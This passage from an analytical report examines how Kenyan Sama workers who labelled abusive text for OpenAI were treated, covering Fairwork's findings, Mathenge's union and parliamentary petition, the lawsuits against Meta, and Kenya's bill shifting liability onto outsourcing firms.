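Some of these changes address the complaints of 2022. Workers had reported that wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, and Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time. It added work-related mental illness to its injury policy and adopted a policy that recognises the right to join a union. It also raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, which is well above the agents' basic pay on the OpenAI project before allowing for inflation. However, the new minimum was only 2%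 higher than the previous one, and Fairwork judged it too low to be a living wage for someone with dependants, because Sama's formula left out the cost of feeding them.

Workers still described bullying, unpaid overtime and a fear that they would lose their next contract if they complained. Fairwork interviewed 32 of them and did not aim for a representative sample. Sama is partly responsible for the gap in the evidence, because it had refused Fairwork access to its sites and permission to survey all staff. Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks proof, so Sama's score of three out of ten does not show that it failed the other seven tests.

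Close supervision also continued. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a Sama worker called Grace describes night shifts for Meta that lasted until six in the morning, while Meta's own system recorded even her bathroom breaks. None of this is much evidence of how people who read abusive text were treated, because Sama had left content moderation in March 2023, before Fairwork's first assessment.

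### Can a job help someone and still exploit them?

A deal can leave both sides better off and still be exploitative. Suppose a driver is stuck in a snowstorm and the owner of the only tow truck for miles demands ten times the usual price. The driver is better off paying than spending the night in the cold, but the owner has used the driver's desperation to take an unfair share of the benefit. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation. Evidence that workers gained from their jobs is therefore not enough to clear Sama. A critic can accept the trial's results and still object to how the parties divided the gains, or to risks that the employer could easily have reduced.

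Defenders reasonably answer that if OpenAI had hired nobody in Kenya, nobody would have accused it of exploiting Kenyans, but the workers would have been poorer. It seems strange to blame a company more for offering a useful job than for offering nothing, and higher costs might drive clients away. Critics can reply that people who make a deal owe each other fair terms in a way that strangers do not, and that better terms were affordable. Doubling an agent's take-home pay would have added $1.32 an hour before tax, or about 11% of OpenAI's rate. That comes to about $16,000 over the 12,000 hours that $150,000 would buy, or about $43,000 even if three dozen people worked full-time for five months. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when Perrigo published his investigation.

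To show that the jobs were good for the workers, defenders would need to follow up all of the workers, including those who never spoke to a journalist, and weigh the income against any lasting illness. Defenders would also need to show that the workers understood the work and could refuse it. OpenAI said it had believed workers could opt out without penalty, but its belief is not evidence that anyone at Sama felt free to do so.

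Critics must show that the terms were unfair, and without Sama's accounts, a large gap between the fee and the wage does not prove this. They have a stronger case that Sama should have done more to protect the workers. Sama knew the material was unpleasant enough to deserve a bonus, and it could have set lower quotas and reserved paid time for individual counselling without waiting for proof that anyone was ill.

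## Whom Mathenge holds responsible and what he asks for

Mathenge holds both OpenAI and Sama responsible, and he thinks the Kenyan government failed the workers too. OpenAI chose the text, defined the categories and paid an hourly fee, while Sama hired the workers, set their wages and arranged their counselling. Outsourcing makes it hard to settle who is responsible for what, because each company can answer a complaint by pointing to the part the other controlled.

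### How OpenAI and Sama answer

In Perrigo's 2023 investigation, OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had believed that Sama offered individual counselling, limited how much explicit text workers read and let them refuse it without penalty. Sama told the Guardian, in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, that workers could see its therapists and also claim back the cost of a psychiatrist. When Wangari asked in 2024 about people who moderate ChatGPT, Sama said it could not comment on OpenAI's measures because it no longer worked on the product. OpenAI did not answer her emails.

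OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its contracts with Sama were worth only about $150,000. Sama employed more than 3,500 people in Kenya and advertised an "ethical AI supply chain". OpenAI paid far more per hour than the workers received, and it was in no position to run a payroll or appoint therapists in Nairobi. A local employer should know better than a distant client how to look after its staff. If Sama promised safeguards it did not provide, it failed OpenAI as well as the workers.

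However, OpenAI weakened this defence when it replied to the workers' petition to parliament. It told ITWeb Africa that it wanted data annotation to happen "humanely and willingly", and that it therefore set and shared its own ethical and wellness standards. A company that sets such standards can also check whether its contractor meets them. OpenAI's researchers audited labels and had labellers redo bad batches, but the company has said only what it believed about the counselling and has not described any checks on it.

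A client can also influence the pace of work without setting a target. If it orders 100,000 labelled passages and pays for 10,000 hours, workers have to label an average of ten an hour. If OpenAI's contracts fixed both the number of passages and the hours, its statement about targets would be true but misleading.

Sama bears the more direct responsibility for how the team fared, because it controlled most of what the workers complain about, including the quotas and the counselling. Mathenge told the Guardian that he tried to explain his team's condition to Sama's wellness department and found it "very non-committal". Sama can say in its defence that it did not write or choose the abusive text, and that it gave up revenue and offered workers another project when it pulled out eight months early. OpenAI bears some responsibility for sending Sama dangerous material without making sure that the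 safeguards existed.

### A union across several firms

Mathenge responded by organising workers from different companies. Musau (2023) reported in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* that more than 150 people who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT had resolved to register a union that May. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

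In 2019 Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content for Sama, started a group there to negotiate over pay and mental health care. Workers say Facebook and Sama ignored the group's demands, destroyed it and forced him to leave Kenya. A single employer would find it harder to break a union that spans several firms, and members can stay in it when their contracts end.

The same breadth makes bargaining difficult. Even if all 150 founders had worked at Sama, they would have been a small minority of its staff. The founders resolved to register a union, but its present size and legal status are unclear. Its members are better known for campaigning than for negotiating with employers.

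### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the ChatGPT team. They wrote that their temporary contracts had not properly described the job and that they had received no psychological support. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* adds that, by their account, Sama let them go without paying everything it owed. They asked parliament to:

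- investigate Sama and other firms that do moderation and AI work for companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and TikTok
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young workers
- propose withdrawing the licences of companies that contribute to exploitation
- regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and extend the Employment Act's protection to outsourced workers
- add exposure to harmful content to the occupational hazards in health and safety law

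The request about occupational hazards could have helped a team like Mathenge's the most, because an employer has to guard against a recognised hazard before anyone is harmed. A worker who sues after falling ill usually has to show that the job caused the illness.

The petition seems to have stalled. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025) lists no petition about Sama or OpenAI reaching the house between July and late November 2023. It does list a petition to ban TikTok, which reached the house that August and received a committee report 13 months later. The workers' petition may have come before the house after November, but Wangari had no outcome to report in May 2024. Cori Crider, a director of Foxglove, the British legal non-profit that backed the petitioners, had told the Guardian that she did not expect a quick response. The Ministry of Labour declined to comment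 in 2023, but a year later its secretary for occupational safety and health, Musa Nyandusi, acknowledged to Wangari that the government had found "loopholes" in its safety policy.

### Tracing the chain, and joining it

In 2025, Mathenge and four other union members requested their personal data to try to trace the contracting chain. If an outsourcing firm had sent a worker's name or performance scores to a client, a full reply could show a link between the two companies without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. Mathenge's request brought him little he could use. Even a full reply would have had limits, because the right to one's own data does not normally cover the contracts in which companies agree fees, quotas and duties of care.

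Mathenge co-founded Techworker Community Africa, which is both a non-profit and a for-profit data agency. The non-profit offers civic education, psychological support and training. The agency sells data work and content moderation, and offers clients teams that can exceed 4,000 people "quickly and affordably". It therefore supplies the kind of labour he campaigns about. Such an agency could pass more of the fee to its workers, but it competes with ordinary outsourcing firms, and clients who choose the cheapest bid put pressure on wages whoever owns the agency.

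His policy work with Partnership on AI brings him closer to the technology firms at the top of the chain. The organisation can advise its members on how to buy data labour responsibly, but it cannot compel them to follow the advice.

### What the film's demands would require

The text that Mathenge published with his film addresses its demands to "tech companies", a phrase that covers both OpenAI and Sama. None of the demands has legal force. If companies accepted them, the work would divide roughly as follows:

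| Demand | What the outsourcing firm would do | What the AI firm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Living wages | Pay them | Pay a fee that covers them and require them in the contract |
| Transparent pay | Explain wages and bonuses to workers | Let the outsourcing firm disclose the fee |
| Transparent and inclusive recruitment | Describe the job honestly and hire fairly | Let applicants know what the work involves and who it is for |
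| Training and internal mobility | Provide both | Nothing, unless the contract pays for them |
| Industry-wide standards | Meet them | Help to set them and buy only from firms that meet them |
| A role for unions | Recognise and negotiate with them | Nothing, unless it agrees to join the talks |

Most of these demands fall on the employer. An AI firm could leave nearly all of them to its contractor and truthfully say that it employs none of the workers. Living wages depend on both companies, because a contractor cannot pay out more than it takes in. The fee Sama received appears to have left room for higher pay, so the demand for living wages falls on Sama first.

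Mathenge also asks for performance-based incentives, which are in tension with his complaint to Wangari that the targets were "so exaggerated". Sama already paid commission for speed and accuracy, and rewarding speed encourages people to read more abusive text in a day. In his written demands, Mathenge refers to well-being in general, but he does not ask for a limit on exposure or for AI firms to accept liability when workers fall ill, both of which would be needed to bind OpenAI.

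Other critics put less faith in what companies might agree to. Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru argued in their 2022 Noema magazine essay, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, that supporting workers who organise across borders should be central to the fight for ethical AI. Miceli later led the project that produced Mathenge's film. Mathenge also believes in organising, but unions are only one item on his list, alongside many measures that companies would control. A company can abandon a voluntary standard more easily than an agreement with an organised workforce.

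The Data Labelers Association, another Kenyan organisation, focuses more on secrecy. Koebler reports that it wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company before starting a second job posing as an AI sex chatbot. At an event the association held in Nairobi in February 2026, one speaker named Apple, Meta and Google's Gemini as the powers that workers were fighting.

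A worker who cannot name the client cannot tell a court or a journalist whom to hold responsible. Mathenge's call for "ethical consumption" also depends on naming the client, since customers cannot avoid a product made on bad terms unless they know which product it is. Companies have good reasons to keep things such as users' data and unreleased products confidential, but those reasons rarely justify hiding a client's name for years after a project ends.

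### The cases against Meta

The petitioners had not sued OpenAI or Sama when they went to parliament. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes two cases against Meta and Sama, which are the main Kenyan tests of whether a technology company is responsible for outsourced workers.

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in the case, partly because it offers its products to Kenyans for profit and earns advertising revenue from them.

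The other case began in March 2023, after Meta closed its moderation hub at Sama. A group of 183 moderators alleged unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta replied that it had never employed them. But a judge treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they had reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling.

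In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go to trial in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta had wronged anyone. Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) reports that the employment court postponed a ruling in the moderators' case yet again in February 2026.

Some of this reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which also offers its product to Kenyans from abroad and whose researchers instructed the labellers. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI was the team's true employer, because the project lasted months rather than years and there is little public evidence that OpenAI supervised individual workers or monitored them through its own software.

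In a new suit, 30 former Meta moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million (about $930,000) each, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Ngugi reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that Mutemi directs, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing.

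Sama is now in liquidation, and Perrigo reports that the company blames lawsuits. A worker who wins only against Sama may have to wait with its other creditors for a share of the proceeds from its assets, so the claims against Meta have become much more important.

### A bill to protect the client

Two months after the appeal ruling, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which runs counter to the courts' rulings. Mutura (2025), in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*, explains that Clause 10 would make the local outsourcing firm solely liable for workers' claims.

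The clause would help workers in one respect, by stopping an outsourcing firm like Sama from shifting blame to its client. SOMO's *Kenya*, a study by a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies, quotes wording that would bar such a firm from arguing in its defence that it was not the real beneficiary of the work. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presented the bill in that light. But workers would lose their claim against the client, which usually has far more money and may have set the working conditions.

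Describing the bill's effect at a town hall in December 2024, President William Ruto told Sama's representative that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Going by the wording SOMO quotes, he was wrong, because Sama would still have been liable and only its clients would have been protected. Cheruiyot said the trade ministry had collected the proposals from industry to make Kenya more attractive to investors, according to Kenyans.co.ke. Meta has denied advocating for the bill.

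By September 2025 the Senate had passed the bill, but the National Assembly had yet to consider it. Thirty-five technology workers had asked the High Court to stop it, arguing that the Senate had given the public no say. SOMO's study, which covers events up to November 2025, still treats the bill as a proposal. Sama's collapse is a strong argument against Clause 10, because under such a law workers like Sama's former ones would have a claim only against a company in liquidation.

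### Would stricter liability drive the work away?

Supporters of the bill say Kenya will lose jobs if foreign companies can be held liable for outsourced workers. Ruto said Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of its legal troubles, and Cheruiyot said outsourcing firms had told him they needed the change to grow.

There is a real danger that a rule meant to protect workers could hurt them by driving away employers like Sama. SOMO reports that Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the dispute in Nairobi. The end of another Meta contract in April 2026 eliminated more than a thousand jobs at Sama, which then closed. There is good evidence that jobs at Sama had raised people's incomes.

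The timing does not prove that liability caused all these losses. A month before the redundancies, Tech-ish covered a Swedish investigation which found that Sama's workers were reviewing intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses. Meta may have left because of bad publicity, or because it wanted to automate the work or give it to a cheaper supplier. Losing such a large client could have pushed Sama towards liquidation even without the lawsuits.

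Companies also exaggerate this threat. When Kenya's transport regulator proposed a 15% cap on the commission that ride-hailing apps take from drivers, Uber called the plan "the most prohibitive in the world". Uber and its rival Bolt warned that it would deter foreign investment and destroy tens of thousands of economic opportunities. The government settled on 18% in 2022. Uber went to court, then withdrew its case and said it would comply. It was still operating in Kenya in November 2025, when a transport union accused it of charging drivers more than the cap.

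Uber needs Kenyan passengers, though, so it could not serve the market from Uganda. An AI company can send text to any country with internet access and enough people who read English. The threat to leave is therefore much more credible from OpenAI or Meta than it was from Uber, and a Kenyan law on its own would probably drive some work out of the country.

Wangari notes that Facebook agreed to pay about six billion shillings to settle a California case over moderators' mental health. If American or European law gave outsourced workers abroad a similar claim, an AI company could not escape liability by moving its contracts from Nairobi to Accra. Lawmakers could keep the cost predictable by limiting companies' duties to a few, such as paying for counselling, capping exposure to abusive material and covering unpaid wages if a contractor fails. The higher cost might still lead companies to buy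 less human labour or automate more of it.
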